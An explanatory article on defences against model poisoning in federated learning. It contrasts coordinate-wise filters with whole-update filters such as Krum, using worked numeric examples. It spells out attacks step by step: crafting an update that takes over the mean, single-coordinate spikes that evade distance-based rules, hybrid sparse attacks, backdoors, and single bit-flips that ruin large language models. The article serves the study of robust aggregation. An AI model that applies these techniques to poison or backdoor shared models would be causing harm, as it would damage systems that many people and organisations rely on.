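# Dimension-wise and vector-wise filtering of poisoned model updates

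## What is the difference between filtering values and filtering clients?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines these changes into a shared model and sends it back to the clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that Google has used the method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

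Because the training data never reaches the server, the server cannot check whether a client computed its contribution honestly. An attacker who controls a client can make it send a poisoned update, with numbers chosen to damage the shared model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Many defences discard suspicious material before the server combines the rest. Dimension-wise filtering goes through the contributions number by number and discards suspicious numbers, while vector-wise filtering judges each client's contribution as a whole and keeps or discards all of it.

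### One round, and why the average is unsafe

A model consists of d parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and d is often in the millions or billions. At the start of each round, the server selects n clients and sends them the current model. Each client runs a few passes of stochastic gradient descent on its own data, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the model's error on a small batch of examples. The client then subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it ended with and sends the server the difference, a list of d numbers called its update. Each number in the update is a coordinate (or dimension) and corresponds to one parameter. The server combines the n updates into one using a formula called an aggregation rule, multiplies the result by a learning rate and adds it to the shared model.

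The usual aggregation rule is the mean, often with more weight for clients that hold more data. Because a server can hardly verify how much data a client holds, *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang et al., 2025) uses the unweighted mean, as many other papers do.

Either way, one malicious client is enough to take over the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in two lines. Call the updates x₁, …, xₙ and suppose that the attacker controls the last one and wants the mean to equal some vector U. The attacker sends

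xₙ = nU − (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ₋₁),

the honest updates cancel, and the mean is exactly U. The same trick works against any fixed weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero.

For example, four honest clients might send the updates (1.0, 0.9, 1.1), (0.9, 1.1, 1.0), (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (1, 1, 1) for a model with three parameters. These sum to (4, 4, 4). A fifth client that wants to reverse the average update to (−1, −1, −1) sends (−9, −9, −9).

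The formula requires knowledge of everyone else's update, but an attacker can do nearly as well without it. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested an attack that relies on honest updates being small once training has almost converged. To replace the current model w with the attacker's model w*, the malicious client sends w* − w multiplied by n. Averaging divides this by n, so with a learning rate of 1 the shared model ends up close to w*.

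### What the attacker may do

Research on these defences usually assumes that f of the n clients in a round are Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that may behave in any way, whether through malice or broken hardware. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the malicious clients collude and know the aggregation rule and every honest update. More recently, *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) assumes that malicious clients coordinate and may know the current model. It also requires f < n/2. Every defence that relies on the majority needs this limit, because if most clients are malicious, the server will take their behaviour for normal.

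In a large system, f varies randomly because the server draws a new sample of clients each round. Sun and colleagues drew 30 clients per round. If 3.3% of all clients are malicious, a sample of that size includes about one malicious client on average. If 0.33% are, one appears about every ten rounds. Anyone using a defence that takes f as a setting therefore has to guess its value.

Researchers disagree about how large the guess should be. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on untargeted attacks commonly assumed the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of clients. They point out that for an app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. In data poisoning, the attacker only alters the training data on a device, and the device then computes its update as usual. They consider up to 0.1% of clients realistic for this attack. In model poisoning, the attacker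 breaks into the device and writes the update directly, which is more powerful and more expensive, so they consider only up to 0.01% realistic. These limits come from surveys and discussions with practitioners, and they apply to systems with thousands of clients or more. They don't apply to a federation of ten hospitals, where a single malicious member is already 10% of the clients.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be an artificial mark that the attacker adds to an image or a feature that occurs naturally. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a classifier labels certain green cars as birds and gets all other cars right. They regard untargeted attacks as easier to detect because overall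 performance falls. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a provider whose model reaches about 80% accuracy has no benchmark to show that it would have reached 85% without the attack. That seems right for small losses, but a collapse would be hard to miss.

### Filtering values

From here on, the fifth client sends a subtler update, (1, 1, 9), whose first two coordinates look honest. The mean of the five updates is (1, 1, 2.6), so the attack more than doubles the step in the third parameter.

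Shejwalkar and colleagues define dimension-wise filtering as filtering potentially malicious values separately for each dimension. The two standard rules entered this field with Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, though both are old tools of statistics. Write xᵢ(k) for coordinate k of client i's update. The coordinate-wise median is

output(k) = the middle value of x₁(k), …, xₙ(k), for each k from 1 to d.

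In the third coordinate the five values, in order, are 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and 9, and the median is 1. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the others:

output(k) = (sum of the n − 2f remaining values) / (n − 2f).

With f = 1, the server drops 0.9 and 9, and the mean of 1, 1 and 1.1 is about 1.03. Yin and colleagues define the rule by the fraction β cut from each end, which is one fifth here. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires an estimate of f.

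In the first coordinate of the example, the values are 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 1.1, both from honest clients. It also drops two honest values in the second coordinate. Over the whole update, it discards six values, five of them from honest clients, and keeps two of the malicious client's three. The rule does not identify an attacker, nor does it need to. It only ensures that an extreme value in a coordinate has no direct effect on the result there.

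Shejwalkar and colleagues put a third rule in this family, sign-SGD with majority voting. Each client sends only a plus or minus sign for each coordinate, and the majority sign decides the direction of the step. A malicious client therefore has the same influence on any one parameter as an honest client.

### Filtering clients

In the same taxonomy, vector-wise filtering aims to remove entire malicious updates. To do this, the server needs to measure how far apart two updates are, normally using the Euclidean distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all d coordinates.

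Blanchard and colleagues show that selecting the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands one attacker but fails against two. The first attacker sends an enormous update, which moves the average of all updates far from the honest ones. The second sends that average, and the server selects it because the average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them.

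Their own rule, Krum, closes this hole by leaving the far-off updates out of the count:

score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ.

Krum outputs the single update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which five clients with one attacker just satisfy, and each score is then the sum of the squared distances to an update's two nearest neighbours. The update (1, 1, 1) lies at a squared distance of 0.02 from each of the other three honest updates, so it scores 0.04. Those three score 0.08 each. The malicious update's two nearest neighbours are at squared distances of 62.42 and 64, so it scores 126.42. Krum therefore returns (1, 1, 1).

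Krum also discards three good updates. Multi-Krum, which practitioners generally prefer, averages m updates instead of returning one. In the 2017 version, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside and repeats this on the rest until it has m updates, which requires n − m > 2f + 2. No value of m meets this condition with five clients and one attacker. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition that does apply, in which the server computes all the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. (Its score counts one more neighbour than the original, which does not change the order here.) With m = 4, the server drops the malicious client's update and averages the four honest ones, again obtaining (1, 1, 1).

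Blanchard and colleagues mentioned this simpler variant but left its proof open, and Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove it robust. They measure robustness by dividing the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the variance of the honest updates, then taking the worst case over everything the attacker might send. For n = 5 and f = 1, their formulas put this ratio at no more than about 7.8 for Krum and about 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 4, and show that no rule can guarantee less than 1/3. Because the first two figures are upper bounds, they suggest that Multi-Krum is the safer choice but don't prove it.

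### Shrinking instead of filtering

The geometric median generalises the ordinary median to vectors. It is the point z that minimises

‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖.

The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances to the updates, so a distant update pulls on it no harder than a near one. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) brought it into federated learning under the name RFA. RFA computes the median with a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which starts from a guess, weights each update in inverse proportion to its distance from that guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. In the paper's experiments, three to five repetitions were enough for a good solution.

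In the example, the process starts from the mean, where the malicious client holds a fifth of the weight and the third coordinate is 2.6. The first step cuts the client's share to about 6% and the coordinate to about 1.47. The second step cuts them to about 1.5% and about 1.13. The process converges on (1, 1, 1), and no client's weight reaches zero at any step.

Norm-bounding is cruder and cheaper. The server sets a maximum length τ, rescales every longer update to that length and averages:

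output = (1/n) × sum of xᵢ × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ‖).

The honest updates in the example have lengths of about 1.73, and the malicious one has a length of about 9.11. With τ = 2, the malicious update shrinks to roughly (0.22, 0.22, 1.98), and the average is (0.84, 0.84, 1.20). The third coordinate is much better than under plain averaging, but the first two are worse because rescaling also shrank the malicious update's two normal values. Shejwalkar and colleagues put this rule in a separate family, vector-wise scaling.

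### Where the evidence lies and what the server removes

"Dimension-wise" and "vector-wise" each specify both the level at which the server looks for evidence of an attack and the level at which it removes something, though a designer can choose the two separately. Zhang and colleagues define vector-wise filtering as removing clients' models based on pairwise distances, and dimension-wise filtering as removing values based on statistics for each coordinate. These definitions describe Krum and the trimmed mean well, but they fit the other rules discussed so far less well.

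| Rule | Level of evidence | What the server removes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | single coordinates | all values but the middle one (or two) |
| Trimmed mean | single coordinates | 2f values per coordinate |
| Krum | whole updates | all updates but one |
| Multi-Krum | whole updates | n − m updates |
| Geometric median | whole updates | nothing |
| Norm-bounding | whole updates | nothing |

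Shejwalkar and colleagues list RFA under vector-wise filtering, even though the geometric median only reweights updates. The mistake is understandable because a weight near zero almost removes an update, but an update at a moderate distance keeps much of its influence. An update's length can also be a reason either to remove it or to shrink it. Sun and colleagues first describe norm-bounding as ignoring every update longer than the threshold, then turn to clipping such updates. In the example, ignoring the long update would give (1, 1, 1), a better result than clipping it. Against an attacker who knows the threshold and stays below it, the two methods are equivalent because neither changes the malicious update.

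Other defences examine parts of each update separately but then remove whole clients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents GAS, which splits the d coordinates at random into p groups. Within each group, the server uses a robust rule to compute a reference and measures each client's distance from it. The server then adds up each client's distances over all the groups and averages the n − f complete updates with the lowest totals.

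Suppose that each group in the example is a single coordinate and the robust rule is the median. The reference is (1, 1, 1). The honest clients have totals of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the malicious client has 8, so the server drops it. The server uses the same evidence as the coordinate-wise median, but it keeps every honest value and removes all three of the attacker's. Liu and colleagues wanted this outcome because honest clients with different kinds of data send different updates, and a rule that discards many of them drifts away from the honest average.

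*MANDERA* (2021) describes a method that also works on single coordinates. The server ranks the clients by value in each coordinate, then computes the mean and variance of each client's ranks and looks for outliers. Ranks discard size, so the malicious 9 in the third coordinate of the example ranks highest, but a value of 1.2 would have ranked highest too. The method depends on patterns across a great many coordinates, and three are far too few to distinguish the malicious client, whose ranks are 3, 3 and 5, from an honest client with ranks of 5, 3 and 1.

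SignGuard, from *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), removes whole updates based partly on their individual entries. Its several filters use statistics on the signs of an update's entries, together with the update's magnitude and its similarity to other updates.

CRAFT, the defence that Shome and Eiers propose, does the opposite by using evidence about whole updates to decide how much single values count. The server compresses each update with a lossy compressor, decompresses it and records five measurements, including how much the update's direction changed and how much its size shrank. It places less trust in clients whose measurements are far from those of the majority. It then takes a coordinate-wise median, weighting each client's values in proportion to this trust. The server excludes no client, so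 even a distrusted one can supply the median in a coordinate where its value falls between those of trusted clients.

Not every taxonomy separates filtering values from filtering clients. *DART* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024), a study of federated learning without a central server, puts the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median in one class, "geometry", along with Bulyan, which applies a Krum-style selection and then a trimmed mean. All six methods compare the clients' updates with one another and need no outside data. But the grouping doesn't show whether a method filters values or clients, which determines what happens to a client like the fifth one here, with one bad value and two good ones.

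## How can one poisoned coordinate pass a test of the whole vector?

Krum easily rejected the fifth client's update, (1, 1, 9), because the model had only three parameters and the honest clients nearly agreed on all of them. Suppose instead that the model has 10,000 parameters, the honest clients disagree about each one as mildly as before, and the fifth client sends the honest average everywhere except for a single 9. Krum now returns the fifth client's update. The 9 is still just as far from the honest values for that parameter, but the 10,000 small disagreements add up to so much distance between the honest clients that one large disagreement no longer stands out.

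El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault turned this effect into an attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). The attack remains the main argument for checking values coordinate by coordinate.

### How much room a distance leaves

Assume that honest values vary around their average with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In one coordinate, the squared difference between two honest clients averages 2σ², with σ² coming from each. Over all d coordinates, therefore,

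‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≈ 2dσ²,

and two honest updates lie about σ√(2d) apart. If the coordinates vary independently, the random variations largely cancel, and almost every honest pair lies at almost exactly this distance. With a million normally distributed coordinates, the squared distance varies by only about 0.14% from pair to pair. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, in *AGGREGATHOR*, compare this to the diagonal of a box. A square with sides of 1 has a diagonal of √2, a cube has one of √3, and a box in d dimensions has one of √d.

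An attacker who knows the honest updates can send their average with an extra amount γ, the spike, in a single coordinate. The average carries almost no noise of its own, so it lies closer to each honest update than the honest updates lie to each other. The attacker can spend this saving on the spike. The squared distance from the malicious update to an honest one is about

dσ² + γ²,

which is no more than 2dσ² as long as γ ≤ σ√d.

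For d = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.01, honest updates are about 14.1 apart, and the spike can be as large as 10. That is 1,000 standard deviations, whereas honest values in that coordinate are rarely more than three standard deviations from the mean.

Colluding clients have even more room under Krum because they can all send the same update. Each then has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero, so only n − 2f − 1 honest updates add to its score. An honest client's score includes n − f − 2 honest neighbours at a squared distance of 2dσ² each (for a spike of at least σ√d). Krum selects the malicious update if

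(n − 2f − 1)(dσ² + γ²) < (n − f − 2) × 2dσ²,

which rearranges to

γ < σ√d × √((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)).

The last factor is 1 for a single attacker. It is √f at the largest f that Krum permits, where n = 2f + 3, which is the same extra factor that El Mhamdi and colleagues give for Krum.

This is consistent with the proofs that Krum and Multi-Krum are robust. With one malicious client in five, the bound of about 4.4 that Bareilles and colleagues give for Multi-Krum allows a squared error of up to 4.4 times the total variance of the honest updates, dσ², or an error of up to 2.1σ√d. All of this error may fall on one coordinate, because the theorem limits only its total size. A coordinate-wise rule satisfies the same kind of bound in each coordinate separately. Each of these bounds depends only on that coordinate's variance, so the factor d disappears.

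### What reaches the model

Dimension-wise rules never compute a distance between updates. In the attacked coordinate, the f malicious values are the largest, and the trimmed mean drops them all. It also drops the f smallest honest values, which leaves the result slightly too high. The median returns an honest value somewhat above the middle honest value. Both results stay within the range of the honest values, however large γ and d become.

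The geometric median falls between these rules and Krum. It lies at the point z where the equally strong pulls of all the updates cancel. Suppose that the attack has shifted z by s in the attacked coordinate. The malicious updates lie further out in that coordinate and pull outwards with a total strength of f. An honest update lies at a distance of about √(dσ² + s²) from z, almost all of it in the other coordinates, so only a small part of its pull opposes the shift. The pulls balance when

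f = (n − f) × s/√(dσ² + s²).

As long as s is small compared with σ√d, this gives

s ≈ f/(n − f) × σ√d.

The geometric median therefore passes on only a fraction of the spike, but that fraction still grows with √d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) cites a proposition that, for normally distributed data, the geometric median's error can be on the order of ε√d if an attacker corrupts a share ε of the samples. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), the attacker causes an error this large by placing all the outliers away from the mean in the same direction.

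El Mhamdi and colleagues tested a rule that they call GeoMed, but it isn't the geometric median in this sense. It is the medoid, the one update among the n received that has the smallest total distance to the others. Since the server selects a complete update, the whole spike enters the model. Counting distances as for Krum gives the medoid's limit:

γ < σ√d × √(2((n − f − 1)/(n − 2f))² − 1).

If 5 of 25 clients are malicious, each update has a million coordinates, and σ = 0.01, the formulas give the following maximum shifts in the attacked coordinate. The last two rows assume that honest values are normally distributed.

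| Rule | Largest shift | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | unlimited |
| GeoMed (medoid) | 14.9 | 1,490 |
| Krum | 12.5 | 1,250 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 20 updates | 3.1 | 310 |
| Geometric median | 2.6 | 260 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.003 | 0.3 |

The good results in the last two rows depend on every honest client sending a meaningful value for the attacked coordinate. In a recommender system, a client's update may cover only the items its user has interacted with, so malicious values can form the majority in a coordinate even when few clients are malicious. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) describes an attack in which 10% of clients were malicious and the median returned the malicious gradient. When the attackers knew all the gradients, they reduced the system's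 performance by over 20% with 3% of clients.

### The attack on Krum, GeoMed and Brute

In the published attack, the malicious clients send the average of the honest updates with a spike in one coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 30 honest and 27 malicious clients, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 21 honest and 18 malicious clients. On MNIST, the malicious clients attacked for only 50 epochs (rounds of updates), but Krum had lost 33% in accuracy by epoch 1,000, and GeoMed produced no useful model.

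Both setups have n = 2f + 3, which is the worst case for Krum. On MNIST, by the formulas, a spike can reach 5.2σ√d against Krum and 13.6σ√d against the medoid, which is consistent with GeoMed's worse result.

Damaskinos and colleagues explain why a model can fail to recover in the 950 rounds after an attack ends, even with a guarantee of convergence. A rule with what they call weak resilience brings the parameters to a region where the loss is flat. The loss of a neural network has many such regions, and in some of them the model is useless. Once a huge weight has moved the model into one of the useless regions, honest gradients may be too small to bring it back. Strong resilience also requires every coordinate of the result to lie within about 1/√d of some honest client's value. Damaskinos and colleagues proved in 2019 that Multi-Krum has weak resilience, and they obtain strong resilience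 from Bulyan, the remedy El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed along with the attack.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also tested a rule called Brute, which kept its accuracy. Brute examines every possible group of n − f updates and averages the group with the smallest distance between its two most distant members. With 27 malicious clients among 57, there are about 14 quadrillion such groups, so the experiments with Brute used only 6 honest and 5 malicious clients, and the results are only loosely comparable with Krum's.

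In theory, Brute is no safer. Five identical malicious updates and one honest update form a tighter group than the six honest ones as long as γ is below about σ√d, and five sixths of the spike would then enter the model. Brute failed on CIFAR-10 when El Mhamdi and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.5, so its success in the main tests may be due more to the training settings than to how it selects updates.

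The server multiplies the combined update by the learning rate, so a spike of 10 moves the weight by 10 in one round at a rate of 1, but by only 2 at a rate of 0.2. At the lower rate, the honest gradients have a better chance of correcting the weight before the next spike. In the MNIST tests, Krum and GeoMed withstood the attack at 0.2 but learned slowly, partly because they return a single update and so lose the benefit of averaging. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) points out that when a model has very many parameters, even the best client's update has at least a few that are far from the mean.

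Batch size affects the spike itself. A client that computes its gradient on b examples averages out some of the noise, so σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√b. The largest possible step in the attacked weight is therefore proportional to

learning rate × √(d/b).

If each client quadruples its batch size, the spike halves. But a model with 100 times as many parameters needs batches 100 times as large to keep the spike the same size. Differences between clients' data also add to σ, and larger batches don't remove that contribution.

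### Does the attack need nearly half the clients?

In the main tests, 46 to 47% of the clients were malicious, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for large systems. But the attack also worked when El Mhamdi and colleagues ran it on MNIST with 9 malicious clients out of 39 and a learning rate of 1. The formula for Krum suggests this is because the factor √d, which accounts for most of the danger, doesn't depend on the share of malicious clients. Going from 27 malicious clients in 57 to 9 in 39 lowers the limit from 5.2σ√d to 1.3σ√d, and the limit never falls below σ√d, even with one attacker.

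The objection is much stronger for Multi-Krum, because averaging dilutes the spike. If the server averages 999 of 1,000 updates and one of those 999 contains a spike of 1,000 standard deviations, the average shifts by about one standard deviation. A lone attacker in a very large round therefore achieves little against Multi-Krum unless the model has far more than a million parameters. In a federation of ten hospitals, the same spike would shift the average by more than 100 standard deviations.

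### Measuring distance differently

The spike passes the test because Euclidean distance adds up the small differences across all coordinates. If the server instead measured the distance between two updates by their largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm), a spike of 1,000 standard deviations would stand out.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that using the maximum norm exposes the server to the opposite attack, in which every coordinate shifts slightly. Among a million normally distributed coordinates, the largest difference between two honest updates is about 7σ, while the honest average differs from each honest update by at most about 5σ. An attacker can therefore shift every coordinate of the average by about 2σ without exceeding the distances between honest updates. The Euclidean distance from this malicious update to the honest average is 2,000σ, twice the distance produced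 by the single spike. All the maximum-norm rules they tested on MNIST failed.

There are many distances between these two. For any whole number p, a distance can be calculated by raising the size of each coordinate's difference to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. The Euclidean distance is the case p = 2. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the largest spike that can pass the test grows at least as fast as the p-th root of d. A higher p reduces the size of that spike but lets small shifts across all coordinates be slightly larger, so changing p only changes which attack works best.

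### Capping single values

A simpler defence is to cap every value before computing any distances. If honest values rarely exceed three standard deviations, the server can cap values at ten, which removes the spike. This is a fair objection to the original attack, but the cap is itself a crude dimension-wise filter, and the server needs a trustworthy estimate of the standard deviation to set it.

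It also leaves the attacker's total budget untouched. Shifting k coordinates by t standard deviations each adds kt²σ² to the squared distance, so a lone attacker passes as long as

kt² ≤ d.

With a million coordinates, the attacker can shift one coordinate by 1,000 standard deviations, 10,000 coordinates by 10, about 444,000 by 1.5, or all of them by 1, all with the same Euclidean norm. If a filter caps each coordinate's shift at ten standard deviations, the attacker can shift 10,000 coordinates by that amount instead of shifting one by 1,000.

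Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such moderate spikes in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier that they report has about 700,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 with 5 malicious clients among 25. Without an attack, accuracy was about 88.5%. When the malicious clients shifted every coordinate by 1.5σ, Multi-Krum removed all their updates and accuracy was 87.4%. When they shifted every coordinate by 1σ, Multi-Krum accepted all their updates and accuracy fell to 45.3%. The formula for Krum puts the boundary for this setup at 1.25σ.

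Their own attack, called the hybrid sparse attack, shifts a small set of sensitive coordinates by 1.5σ and all the others by much less, about 0.25σ here. Under Multi-Krum, accuracy fell to 15.5%, not far above the 10% of random guessing. If the sensitive set is half a percent of the coordinates, a setting that the paper uses, the shifts add only about 5% of the squared distance that Krum would let pass. These shifts were therefore almost undetectable, whereas shifting every coordinate by 1.5σ had given the malicious clients away.

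Comparing this attack with one that uses only the small shifts gives a rough idea of what the concentrated part contributes:

| Rule | Accuracy, small shifts only | Accuracy, hybrid sparse attack |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 55.8% | 15.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8% | 53.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 45.1% | 39.5% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 48.7% | 52.8% |

Multi-Krum lost by far the most, as expected from the √d argument. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the results for the trimmed mean under the hybrid attack varied by 17 percentage points, so its loss may be partly due to chance. The low figures for the median come mostly from the small shifts, which exploit a different weakness.

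RFA did no worse under the hybrid attack because many of the sensitive coordinates were in the network's last layer, where honest values vary most. A shift of 1.5σ there is a large distance, so RFA gave the malicious updates less weight. When Özfatura and colleagues limited the number of attacked coordinates in that layer, accuracy under RFA fell to 42.7%.

The attack's success also depends on which coordinates it changes. Özfatura and colleagues chose them with a network-pruning method meant to identify the weights a network needs most. Choosing coordinates at random worked about as well when the attack changed a moderate share of them, but poorly when it changed very few. Attackers can also optimise directly against the selection rule, as *Bypassing Krum* (2026) shows for backdoors.

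Colluding clients can mount these attacks without seeing the honest updates, although Damaskinos and colleagues concede that the original attack takes a powerful adversary. The colluders can estimate the honest average by computing honest updates on their own data and averaging them. With f such updates, the room for a spike falls only from σ√d to σ√(d(1 − 1/f)) if all clients have similar data. Five colluders keep 89% of that room, while a lone attacker with no outside knowledge has none. In a consistent result, Özfatura and colleagues gave the malicious clients no information about honest gradients and found the attacks at least as strong as with that information.

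### Single parameters in large models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. In a model with billions of parameters, an attacker could change one coordinate by an enormous amount and still pass a test of the whole vector, but one weight might also matter less. Research on damaged language models suggests that some single weights still matter a great deal.

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) flipped bits in the stored weights of seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, allowing only changes that kept each weight within the normal range of its layer. With weights in the common 16-bit format, flipping one bit reduced every model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to zero. Qwen3-14B had scored 77% before. Each model had 8 to 53 bits that were individually enough to push accuracy below random guessing. Models with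 8-bit weights were somewhat harder to break when the attack could change only those weights, and Gemma3-12B then took five flips.

Larger, cruder changes are also effective. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that one targeted bit flip in a parameter's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, reduced the accuracy of three reasoning models to 0%. In one case the flip made the parameter non-finite, which a server could easily check for.

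Most weights are not like this, however. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) found that multiplying a particular weight of LLaMA2-13B by four made the model produce nonsense, while changing randomly chosen weights had no significant effect. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set previously identified "super weights" to zero in five models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect.

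An attacker therefore has to know which parameters to change. A malicious client is well placed to find out, because the server sends it the whole model and it can compute gradients. Guo and colleagues scored only 15,569 of Qwen3-14B's 14.8 billion parameters in their search, and they report search times of tens of minutes for such models.

The distance test would allow the change. With 14.8 billion parameters, σ√d is about 122,000 standard deviations. Even if honest updates had a standard deviation of only 0.00001 in each coordinate, a spike could reach 1.2, enough to turn a weight of 0.5 into −0.5. Since −0.5 would look like an ordinary weight, a server that checked only the range of the new model's weights would miss the change. The trimmed mean would remove it because no honest client moves that weight so far in one round.

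This is still indirect evidence about federated learning. Guo and colleagues damaged finished models through faults in computer memory, but a federated model keeps training, which may repair some of the damage.

Clients that fine-tune a large model may also send much less than a full update. With LoRA, a common method, they train small additional matrices and leave the original weights unchanged. Subramanian and colleagues trained 2.1 million numbers this way for a model with 1.28 billion parameters, which lowers σ√d from about 36,000 to about 1,450 standard deviations. Most of the super weights were in different layers from the LoRA matrices, so a client could not have changed those weights directly. Accuracy stayed at about 62.8% when the 1,000 positions that LoRA had changed most were frozen. This suggests that LoRA does not depend on any single position, but pushing one to an extreme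 value could do far more harm than freezing it.

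## What if every client's update contains some bad values?

Krum and Multi-Krum look for updates that agree with most of the others, which only helps if most updates have nothing wrong with them. Suppose instead that 1% of all values are bad and that they fall at random, on any client and any coordinate. An update with 1,000 coordinates is then wholly clean with probability

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

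so a server would need about 23,000 clients to expect a single clean update. With a million coordinates, even one bad value in a million leaves fewer than half of the updates clean. Within any one coordinate, though, about 99% of the values are still good, and a median copes easily.

### The generalised Byzantine model

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) represent a round of training in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* as a table with one row per client and one column per coordinate. In the usual model, bad values occupy at most f whole rows. In their generalised Byzantine model, bad values can be anywhere in the table, as long as no column contains more than q of them. The usual model is the special case in which the bad values all lie in the same q rows.

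They then define what a rule must achieve in this setting. Let g be the true gradient, which honest clients' gradients equal on average, and let A be the rule's output. The rule has dimensional Byzantine resilience if, whichever q values per column the attacker replaces,

E[A] · g ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0

for some fixed angle α below 90°. Here E[A] is the average output over the randomness in the honest gradients. The condition means that the average step still lowers the model's error. A second condition limits how wildly A can vary, by bounding its second, third and fourth moments in terms of those of an honest gradient. Under further assumptions about the loss and the learning rate, a rule that meets both conditions brings the gradient to zero.

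### Why choosing a good update fails

The mean fails with one bad value per column, since a single malicious client can set it to any vector.

To show that Krum can fail, Xie and colleagues corrupt the table along its diagonal, starting with the first client's first value, then the second client's second value, and so on. Each column contains at most one bad value, but every row contains one, so any update Krum returns includes a bad value as large as the attacker chooses. The same proof applies to the medoid and any other rule that outputs one of the updates it received.

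A small example shows what happens to the other rules. Five clients each send five values. The first client's first value is 9, the second client's second value is 9, and so on, and all the other values are 1.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Mean | (2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6) |
| Krum | one update, such as (9, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 4 updates | (3, 3, 3, 3, 1) or the same in another order |
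| Geometric median | (2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

All five updates are equally far from one another, so Krum has no basis for choosing one, and the geometric median is no better than the mean. If the attacker replaces each 9 with a billion, the errors of the first four rules grow in proportion.

A statistical theorem in *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) shows that this problem extends beyond the example to any estimate that shifts and rotates along with the data. An attacker who can replace n/d values per column, rounded up, can move such an estimate arbitrarily far. The theorem applies to Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median because they depend on Euclidean distances, which shifts and rotations leave unchanged. A neural network has far more parameters (d) than a round has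 clients (n), so one bad value per column is enough.

The attacker can move every row onto the same distant plane by changing one value in each row, and an estimate with this symmetry must then lie on that plane too. The coordinate-wise median avoids this because it depends on the choice of coordinate axes, so rotating the data does not simply rotate the median.

The theorem doesn't cover norm-bounding either, because norm-bounding measures the length of each update rather than the distances between updates. It still does badly here, because a single value of 10²⁰ makes the server shrink the client's whole update, which reduces all of its good values to almost nothing.

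### Cellwise outliers in statistics

Statisticians call these scattered bad values cellwise outliers, and whole bad rows casewise outliers. In *Challenges of cellwise outliers*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023) trace the problem to seminar talks in Zürich in the early 1980s, when the available tools seemed inadequate. Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009) published the first model in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data*.

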